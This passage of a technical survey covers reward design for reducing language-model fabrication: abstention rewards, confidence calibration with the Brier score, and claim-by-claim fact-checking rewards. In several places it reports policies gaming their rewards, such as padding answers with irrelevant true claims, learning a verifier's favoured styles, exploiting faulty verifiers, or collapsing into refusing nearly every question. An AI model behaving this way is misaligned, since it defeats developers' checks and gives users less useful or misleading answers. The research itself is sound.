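They then repeated the runs without any reward from the hard questions. The median stayed at 100% throughout, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the refusals on easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero in the collapsed models and large in the comparison runs.

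The 7-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained only once, already refused about half of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered to 100% by about step 7,900, but the average reached only 65%. Most developers would have stopped training long before the recovery. But the researchers had chosen the mix of questions to meet their first condition, and they didn't test policies that can refuse in their own words.

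These results seem to conflict with TruthRL, in which a ternary reward greatly reduced wrong answers without making the model refuse everything. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL used λ = 1, so there was no larger penalty for GRPO to erase. They also suggest that TruthRL's training questions were easy enough, perhaps because of retrieved documents, that a model could answer all of them without losing points overall.

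The second explanation is less convincing for answers from memory. Before training, Qwen was right on only 39% of the CRAG test questions it attempted without retrieval, well below 50%. After training, it abstained on about two-thirds of those questions but answered the rest fairly accurately. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, answering everything would have lost points, and one of the other conditions must have failed. A policy that can refuse in many ways, at any point in its answer, may have a less uniform signal than one that chooses between two tokens, as in Che and colleagues' experiment.

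### Changing the reward for abstaining

Other researchers have seen the collapse with λ = 1. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions with the same ternary reward as TruthRL. With 64 questions per training batch, the policy soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

They trace this to the groups early in training. Most of the groups that mixed abstentions with other outcomes contained no correct answers. Abstaining always scores best in such groups, so the policy learns to abstain before it has had time to find the answers it could give.

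KARL therefore changes the reward depending on whether any sample in the group is correct. If at least one is, a correct answer earns +1, and both abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this rule and the other half use a binary reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, which does not encourage abstaining when every attempt fails. In the second stage, all questions use the rule based on group correctness.

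The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers on NaturalQuestions. The rest are abstentions.

| Method | Llama, right | Llama, wrong | Qwen, right | Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 44.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 63.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 24.2 |

KARL gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than prompting, for both models. Gao and colleagues conclude that it reduces hallucination without losing accuracy, but this is true only compared with the untrained model. Llama got 56.3% right when trained with the binary reward. Compared with that, KARL lowered right answers by 13.6 points and wrong answers by 27 points.

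How KARL compares with the ternary reward depends on how many points a wrong answer loses. If it loses one point, KARL does slightly better for Llama (26.0 points per 100 questions, compared with 23.4) and worse for Qwen (2.1, compared with 6.8).

KARL's rule sets a lower threshold for answering than the ternary reward does, which helps explain these results. If seven samples in a group of eight attempt the question, each with probability p of being right, the eighth earns +1 for abstaining only when all seven fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁷. If it answers instead, it earns +1 with probability p. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling, abstaining is better only when (1 − p)⁷ > p, which means p is below about 20%. The ternary reward's threshold is 50%, so KARL's policies should guess more often, as they did in these results.

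The mixture in the first stage also mattered. When all first-stage questions used the binary reward, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, because it no longer produced any abstentions for the new rule to reward. Jha and colleagues had seen the same problem with a model that hardly ever abstained to begin with.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied search agents, models that run several searches before they answer. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. An abstention reward of just 0.05 led an agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of questions, although in theory that reward should favour abstaining only when the agent has less than a 5% chance of being right. This may be because GRPO's rescaling cancels the size of the abstention reward in groups with no correct answers.

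Their method gives each question its own abstention reward. Before this training, they estimate the probability p that an ordinary agent answers the question correctly, and set the reward to

1 − p^γ

They call γ, which lies between 0 and 1, the "courage" factor. Lower values make abstaining less attractive. For a question with p = 30%, abstaining earns 0.70 when γ = 1 and 0.21 when γ = 0.2. Answering earns 0.30 on average, so the agent should abstain in the first case and answer in the second. During training, the method also lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict, and raises it when the agent refuses less often. This can correct a drift towards refusal.

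The next results are averages over three sets of questions, where each question requires several facts. These agents had first learnt to search by imitating a stronger model.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
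| Adjusted, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

With γ = 0.2, the agent made about as many errors as with a fixed reward of 0.2, but its share of right answers was four percentage points higher. This advantage mostly disappears for more cautious agents. Compared with a fixed reward of 0.4, γ = 0.5 raised the share of right answers by 1.5 points and wrong answers by 1.7. The method is more valuable for agents trained from scratch, because fixed rewards failed completely for them. With γ = 0.2, such an agent got 45.9% right and refused 24.6%.

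*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward but adjusts the advantage of abstentions after GRPO has calculated it, adding 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the samples that attempted the question. If a group has two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage rises from 0.44 to 0.87. With five right and two wrong, it falls from −0.44 to −0.87. Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward itself, but that also changed the group's average and weakened the push towards correct answers.

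The adjustment strengthens the push both toward answering and toward abstaining without moving the 50% threshold. It makes abstaining even more attractive in groups with no correct answers, although Gao and colleagues blame those groups for the collapse.

The measured benefit of *TIAR* was small. Pan and colleagues tested it on AbstentionBench, which checks whether models abstain on questions that have no good answer, such as those with false premises. Their main measure, abstention F1, is high when a model abstains on most of the unanswerable questions and on few others. *TIAR* beat the ordinary ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same average accuracy. They trained each model only once, and a method with no effect could easily win 17 of 31 comparisons.

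*UCPO* (2026) changes GRPO's rescaling more directly, by normalising uncertain and definite answers separately. All of these methods still let the policy avoid being graded on an answer by refusing to give one.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to refuse during training. The policy has to answer every question and report how confident it is. The developer applies a confidence threshold only after deployment, replacing any answer that falls below it with "I don't know".

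To teach honest confidence, they use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging forecasts. In the form they use, higher is better:

score = 1 − (outcome − confidence)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the policy has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
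| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c, its average score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Only the last term depends on c, so the model scores highest on average when it honestly states c = p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The policy gets a graded outcome for every question, so it keeps receiving feedback, unlike when it stopped answering. If its stated confidence c is below its probability p of being correct, training pushes c up in proportion to p − c, however low c has become. This holds for a model with a separate numerical output for confidence. When the model writes its confidence as text, the push can still fade for numbers it almost never writes, but models usually start out overconfident rather than underconfident.

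The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a policy can get the maximum score of 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A policy that has a 30% chance of being right and states 30% confidence averages only 0.79. The reward therefore also has to reward correct answers.

If a correct answer earns one extra point, an honest policy's average reward is p² plus a constant. This increases with p, but very slowly for hard questions. Raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01, compared with 0.17 for raising it from 80% to 90%. Che and colleagues recommend giving more than one point for correctness. With the two points they used in their experiments, raising p from 0 to 10% adds 0.11.

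They tested this reward on the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions that cleared the 82% confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The share reached 98% in a single run with the larger model. But a small added component produced the confidence scores from the model's internal state before the model answered, so these runs don't show what happens when a model states its confidence in words.

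### Better labels on the same errors

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write its confidence. The model reasons, answers the question, discusses what might be wrong, and then writes its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

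The researchers started from Qwen 2.5 7B and trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They used GRPO without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation.

The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on a binary reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

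| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on the binary reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming to be certain of every answer. RLCR almost eliminated this error on HotpotQA and more than halved it on the other datasets. The improvement came mainly from the reward, since asking the binary-reward model to discuss its uncertainty only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the discussion. Leaving the discussion out also cut the RLCR model's average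 answer from 249 tokens to 113, close to the binary-reward model's 92.

RLCR did not reduce fabrication on HotpotQA. The model trained with it answered 37.9% of the questions wrongly, compared with 37.0% for the model trained with the binary reward. The wrong-answer rate fell by about two percentage points on the other datasets, but it rose by nearly two points on unfamiliar questions after training on mathematics instead. RLCR's main effect was to lower the model's confidence in answers likely to be wrong.

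Even those labels are less informative than the calibration error suggests. A model that is right 62% of the time could get a calibration error of zero by assigning 62% confidence to every answer, but users couldn't tell from this which answers to doubt. Its average squared error would be 0.24, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

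A developer could still use the labels to withhold answers below a confidence threshold, and could change that threshold without retraining the model. But with labels this imprecise, a high threshold would also remove many correct answers. Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions, where Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

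The method also gives a single number for the whole answer. That suits a question with one short answer, but in a longer text the reader could not tell from the number which claim to check.

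## Rewards based on checking facts

A one-page biography may contain thirty factual claims, some true and some invented. Since 2023, several groups have used programs to check the facts in such answers, often claim by claim, and trained policies on the results.

### From an answer to its claims

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary person: "Marta Lindqvist was a botanist from Uppsala, born in 1902. She wrote a field guide to mosses and won the Nordic Botany Medal." A typical checking program works in four steps.

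1. A language model splits the text into claims that each state one fact.
2. A search engine looks for passages about each claim, on the web or in Wikipedia.
3. A second language model, the verifier, decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
4. The program combines the verdicts into a score.

| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | A university page describes her as one | Supported |
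| She came from Uppsala | The same page agrees | Supported |
| She was born in 1902 | The page gives 1912 | Contradicted |
| She wrote a field guide to mosses | A library catalogue lists it | Supported |
| She won the Nordic Botany Medal | Nothing mentions such a medal | Open |

Two widely used programs of this kind are FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, and VeriScore, which uses web search and ignores statements that nobody could verify. Both count a claim as right only if the evidence supports it, so they would give this biography a score of 3 out of 5.

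Researchers have used several rules for the last step. Let T be the number of claims in an answer and F the number supported. The simplest score is the share of claims supported, F / T. A smoothed version, F / (T + 1), avoids dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. A points rule might add 2 for each supported claim and subtract 3 for each unsupported one. A pass/fail rule gives 1 unless the evidence contradicts something in the answer.

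| Answer | F / T | F / (T + 1) | Points | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biography above | 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with the right birth year | 80% | 0.67 | 5 | 1 |
| "She was a botanist" | 100% | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | undefined | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twenty true claims about mosses | 100% | 0.95 | 40 | 1 |

The last row scores best or ties for best under every rule, although it doesn't answer the question. The second row passes the pass/fail test despite its invented medal, because no document contradicts it.

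The rules also differ in how likely a doubtful claim must be to be supported before including it raises the expected score. Under the points rule, a claim with probability p of being supported adds 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, so p must be above 60%. Under the smoothed rule, p must be above the answer's current score, F / (T + 1). An answer with nine supported claims out of nine scores 0.9, so adding a tenth claim with an 85% chance of being supported would lower its expected score. The pass/fail rule is stricter, since any claim that might be contradicted lowers the chance of passing. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with twenty passes 36%.

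### Comparisons that the more accurate answer wins

Fact checks can also produce ordinary pairwise comparisons. The developer samples two answers, checks both, and marks the one with the higher share of supported claims as preferred. These data have the same form as raters' choices, so if a policy trained on them fabricates less, the problem with RLHF must lie largely in the limits of what raters can judge.

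In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on Llama models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people, scored them with FActScore, and trained with DPO on every pair with unequal scores, up to 45 per person. They did the same with questions about 150 medical conditions, then tested the trained models on other people and other conditions. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2.

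| Model | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Medical, right | Medical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Pairs chosen by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Pairs chosen by the model's own consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Compared with SFT, training on the FActScore pairs removed more than half of the wrong biographical claims and about half of the wrong medical ones, and it increased the number of correct claims. The comparison with Llama 2 Chat is less fair, because Meta trained that model for general conversation, while the new policies were trained on the tasks in the test. When Tian and colleagues applied their method to the chat model itself, wrong claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 in biographies, but only from 5.5 to 5.3 in medical answers.

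The researchers used FActScore both to choose the preference pairs and to grade the results, so the policy might have learnt to score well on it without becoming more accurate. To check, they hired people to compare answers from the Llama 1 models with Wikipedia. These people found that the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers.

The method in the last row of the table used no documents. The researchers turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", asked a model the question 20 times, and scored the claim by how often the most common answer came up. Preference pairs based on these scores also reduced errors, which supports Schulman's view that a model has usable information about what it knows.

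Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, extended the approach to general instructions, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their ordinary preference pairs came from the model's own ratings of how well an answer followed the instruction, and their factuality pairs from a claim checker. These are the results for biographies:

| Training | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
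| SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT, then ordinary pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| SFT, then factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| SFT, then both | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| SFT on the model's own factual answers, then both | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training on ordinary preference pairs made the biographies about a fifth longer, with 31% more wrong claims and 17% more right ones. Adding 3,315 factuality pairs to the 18,454 ordinary ones reversed more than half of the increase in wrong claims. Training on factuality pairs alone produced the fewest wrong claims, but a judge model preferred the policy trained on ordinary pairs about 59% of the time.

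A smaller experiment in *FLAME* shows that training on more accurate winning answers can increase errors when those answers draw on retrieved documents. Lin and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write biographies with the help of retrieved documents, and used these as the winners and the model's unaided biographies as the losers. On average, 55% of the claims in the winners were correct, compared with 39% in the losers. Yet training on these pairs raised the number of wrong claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. When both answers in each pair came from the unaided model, errors fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.7. The researchers' explanation is that the retrieved facts were new to the model, the same problem Schulman saw in example answers.

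Comparisons can reduce fabrication if whoever picks the winner has checked the facts and the winner contains only facts that were available to the policy. Raters without documents don't meet the first condition, and answers written by a model with access to more information don't meet the second. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) presents a newer method that keeps existing preference data, adds a true/false factuality label to the answers, and uses the labels to correct pairs whose winner is the less factual answer.

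### Using the check as the reward

Pairs collected before training go out of date as the policy changes. The alternative is to check the answers the policy is currently writing and use the score as the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on two Qwen 3 models, using factual questions from real chatbot conversations. For the paper's own reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checks the whole answer against eight retrieved passages, without splitting the answer into claims, and gives 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

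They compared this with a continuous reward based on VeriScore, with a general AI judge that scored answers from 0 to 10 for overall quality, and with SFT and DPO on answers chosen by VeriScore. The figures for long answers are the percentage of claims that were wrong, averaged over two test sets. The figures for short answers are the percentage of questions answered wrongly when the model could say "I don't know".

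| Training | 8B, long | 8B, short | 4B, long | 4B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 68.7 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 69.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 68.5 |
| AI judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| Pass/fail | 37.5 | 27.6 | 37.7 | 41.9 |

The judge's result matters most for the question of richer rewards, because the judge rates how good an answer is on an eleven-point scale, which a single comparison can't do. Training on its scores still made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1. A finer scale evidently doesn't help when the scores depend little on whether claims are true.

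The pass/fail reward did best in every column. It did well on long answers even though the test counted unsupported claims as wrong, while the reward penalised only contradictions. The policy probably can't predict which of its doubtful claims a document will contradict, so it learns to leave out doubtful claims in general. In biographies, the 8B policy's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

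On short questions, an abstention earns 1, the same as a correct answer. The formula for the answering threshold then gives p* = 1, so a policy that followed the reward alone would answer only when certain. In practice, the 8B policy abstained on 55% of questions in PopQA, a set about people and things of varying fame, and on 28% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Wrong answers fell by 44 percentage points on PopQA and 22 on GPQA, while right answers fell by about 2 points on PopQA and 5 on GPQA. Only the KL penalty and the limited length of training kept the policy from abstaining more often. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had not removed the knowledge.

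The researchers also ran ten tests of other skills, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, in which a language model judges open-ended answers, were the most sensitive to the choice of reward. These are the scores for the 8B model:

| Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 55.7 | 17.4 | 61.2 |
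| DPO | 53.0 | 18.3 | 61.2 |
| AI judge | 55.0 | 18.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 42.2 | 14.9 | 59.6 |
| Pass/fail | 53.9 | 17.9 | 62.2 |

The pass/fail reward preserved these skills better than VeriScore did, though some of that advantage may come from how the experiment was set up. The researchers stopped a run if its score on any of these same tests fell by more than 10%, so the results partly reflect that selection. Their description of the VeriScore reward also includes no term for relevance, and the model trained with it tended to drift into generalities.

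Chen, Asai and colleagues prevented the drift with a single strict pass/fail verdict on the whole answer, so that a change of style gained nothing unless it removed the errors. When they instead turned VeriScore into a binary reward, with a cut-off at 0.5, answers still got worse on AlpacaEval. A 0–10 factuality rating from the same model that gave the pass/fail verdicts also did worse than those verdicts, because the policy learnt which writing styles that model rated more highly.

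Such strictness can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If an answer makes twenty claims and each has an 80% chance of passing, the whole answer passes about 1% of the time. In a group of eight such answers, the chance that at least one passes is about 9%. In the other 91% of groups, every reward is zero, and so is every advantage. Shorter answers pass more often, so training on hard questions reinforces them.

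### Saying less, or changing the subject

A model can most easily avoid false claims by making fewer claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this in one comparison when they set the KL coefficient β to 0.001. The policy wrote short, uninformative answers that rarely contained errors, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. In their main results, they used 0.003 for the 4B model and 0.001 for the 8B model, so the safe value may differ between models.

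Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent it through the reward itself. Using the smoothed score from earlier, they set

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The second term, weighted by λ, rewards detail. For the third term, a language model judges whether the answer or one from the starting model is better overall, including whether it addresses the question. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

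They added the third term because a detailed, accurate answer can still miss the question. In an early run, the policy answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often a stronger judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

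| Reward | Claims supported | Supported per answer | Unsupported per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

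With the accuracy-only reward, this policy produced more supported claims than the starting model, probably because F / (T + 1) rises with the number of claims when their accuracy stays the same. However, its answers became less relevant, and rewarding detail made that worse. The researchers' main model therefore uses the accuracy and relevance rewards, with λ = 0. Adding the relevance term lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and raised the win rate by eleven.

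This experiment is also a fairly close test of comparisons against scores. A DPO policy trained on pairs chosen by VeriScore reached 67.8% supported claims, nearly the same as the 69.7% from using accuracy directly as a reward. The DPO policy's win rate was lower, at 37.8%, but both policies lost relevance because neither training signal measured it. DPO fell far behind in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, but that gap may be due more to fixed data, or to the way training began, than to the use of comparisons.

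*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers against a list of facts prepared in advance. Its reward also includes a penalty for excessive length and a score from an ordinary preference reward model, which protects qualities that fact checking doesn't measure.

### An independent test

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated five published methods, including *FLAME* and *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and could not fully reproduce the results of any of them. In its original set-up, *FLAME* again improved accuracy, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, down from the 51.2% originally reported. The claim that *FLAME* improves accuracy without making answers less helpful therefore did not hold up.

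They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested all five policies on the same questions. None was substantially better than the untrained model. After training with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 34.2% of claims in biographies were supported, compared with 35.1% before. That run used only a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted a small set of added weights, so it doesn't refute the published 23-point gain, but it suggests that the gain is hard to get with little compute.

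The same policy became much worse at admitting ignorance. On 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the untrained model abstained on 81% and was wrong on 15%, while the trained model abstained on 41% and was wrong on 53%. "I don't know" contains no claims, so it gets an accuracy score of 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a single correct claim gets 0.5. Any chance of being right therefore makes answering score better on average than abstaining. The supervised stage may have caused much of this decline, however, since Amatya and colleagues found that reinforcement learning itself had little effect on short-answer accuracy.

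The researchers also looked for true claims that had nothing to do with the question. These appeared in 36% of the policy's biographies. The reward rose with the number of such claims, which the researchers call reward hacking. But the share was between 36% and 46% for every model that wrote long answers, so this policy was at the low end. The reward doesn't discourage irrelevant claims, but these figures don't show that it caused them.

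### When the verifier is wrong

Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It usually errs by rejecting a true claim, often because the search found nothing about it.

Let a be the share of false claims that a verifier accepts and b the share of true claims that it rejects. A claim with probability p of being true then has this chance of being accepted:

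a + (1 − a − b) · p

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant a. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the training signal is then multiplied by 1 − a − b. In a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, VeriScore's audited error rates correspond to a ≈ 0.04 and b ≈ 0.27, so about 69% of the signal remains.

Under a rule with penalties, such errors also move the threshold for including a claim. The points rule favours including a claim when its chance of acceptance is above 60%, which at these error rates means the claim has to be at least 80% likely to be true. The policy would learn to leave out many claims that are probably right, and a developer might mistakenly conclude that the penalty is too high.

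This calculation assumes that errors are random. Real verifiers make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a policy can learn to exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested deliberately faulty verifiers, such as one that rewards any answer containing a certain keyword. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), a verifier that systematically accepts wrong answers can stall training or make it collapse, and the pattern of errors matters more than the overall rate. That work concerns questions with a reference answer. Long factual answers give a policy more room to find such weaknesses.

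The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the methods changed. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Missing evidence is especially a problem for detecting fabrication, because no document is likely to mention an invented medal or court case. A verifier that requires support will reject the invented claim, but it will also reject true facts that few people have written about. If it rejects only claims that the evidence contradicts, it will accept both. Requiring the policy to cite its evidence, which a later section discusses, moves some of the work of finding that evidence from the verifier to the policy.

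### Cost, and reward models that guess

Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography, at a cost of roughly $4. The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on 128 answers per step. At VeriScore's speed, checking them one after another would take more than four hours. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the average time per answer to under five seconds by running the work in parallel. Their verifier used 32 high-end graphics processors, and training and writing the answers used another 40. Checking the whole answer in one pass is two to four times as fast as VeriScore, but it relied on documents collected in advance, so the verifier may have had no evidence for checking an unexpected claim.

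Another option is to check only some answers and train a reward model to predict the results. The reward model then has to score claims using what it learned in training, which will sometimes not include the relevant facts. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this case by training reward models to predict whether answers to trivia and exam questions were correct, and varying the labels on questions about unfamiliar subjects. The reward models scored unfamiliar answers according to what had usually been true of unfamiliar training examples, giving high scores if those answers had all been correct and low scores if they had all been wrong.

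Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm by scoring too high, which teaches the policy to add false details, than by scoring too low, which leads it to leave out true ones. They therefore propose a conservative reward model, which gives low scores when it is uncertain.

To build one, they sampled answers from Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model they would also train as the reward model, and scored them with FActScore, using the points rule of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. Llama 2 7B's answers about subjects unfamiliar to it are mostly false, so the reward model learns to give such subjects low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5 has broader knowledge, its answers include true claims that are unfamiliar to the smaller model, and the reward model learns to treat unfamiliar claims as plausible.

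The table gives the share of claims that were true after training policies with PPO against each reward model.

| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reinforcement learning policies gave about the same number of true claims, so the difference came from false ones. Both reward models had learnt from the same fact checker and differed only in which model had written their training answers. The same problem could affect reward models trained on raters' comparisons if those include answers from a better-informed model, but the experiment didn't test this.

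Conservative scoring mostly makes answers vaguer on unfamiliar subjects. When asked about the premise of the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model made up a plot about a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is still wrong because it wasn't a series of films.

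## Feedback that marks where the error is

A program that checks a biography claim by claim identifies which claims failed. Most of the fact-checking rewards described so far then combine the verdicts into one score for the whole answer, which discards the location of the errors. The training algorithm must infer which parts of a 200-word answer led to the score, a problem called credit assignment.

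### How one score spreads over an answer

Reinforcement learning changes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) according to that token's advantage. GRPO usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a policy invents a medal in this answer about the imaginary botanist from earlier: "Marta Lindqvist was a botanist. She won the Nordic Botany Medal. She wrote a field guide to mosses."

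Suppose a true sentence earns 0.5 points, a fabricated one loses 0.5, and 60% of the policy's sentences are true. An average sentence then earns 0.1 points, and an average three-sentence answer earns 0.3. This answer earns 0.5, which is 0.2 above average. The table shows each sentence's advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Sentence | One score for the answer | A score for each sentence | The same, with later sentences counted |
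|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| She won the medal | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| She wrote a field guide | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

When the whole answer gets one score, training makes the invented medal more likely, because the rest of the answer was good enough to outweigh it. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure in reasoning models, where GRPO-style training reinforces wrong steps in successful solutions.

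The last column is closer to PPO, which can also credit a sentence with rewards that come after it. This makes some sense, since one false statement may lead to others, but it makes the original error harder to locate. PPO's extra network could in principle locate the error without any marks, if its estimate of the reward fell as soon as the policy mentioned the medal, but it would have to learn to do that from whole-answer scores.

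On average, a single score still favors true sentences over fabricated ones, because over many answers the effects of the other sentences cancel out and the one-point difference remains. But in a ten-sentence answer, if each sentence is true or false independently, the other nine make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Training therefore needs many samples to separate a one-point difference from that noise, and longer answers need more.

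### Marked errors at the price of comparisons

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared marked errors with ordinary preferences at equal labelling cost. Their policy, a small model called T5-large, answered questions from supplied passages, so a factual error was a statement that the passages contradicted or didn't support. Workers read one answer per question and marked three kinds of fault:

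- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- incorrect or unverifiable facts
- missing information

The workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The researchers therefore scored factual accuracy for each sentence, relevance for each part of a sentence, and completeness once for the whole answer.

Each fault has its own reward model. The factual model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, and scores each sentence +1 if it predicts no error there and −1 if it predicts one. Training multiplies this score by 0.5 and assigns the result to the last token of the sentence. The completeness model is trained on pairwise comparisons, like an ordinary reward model, but the comparisons concern only missing information.

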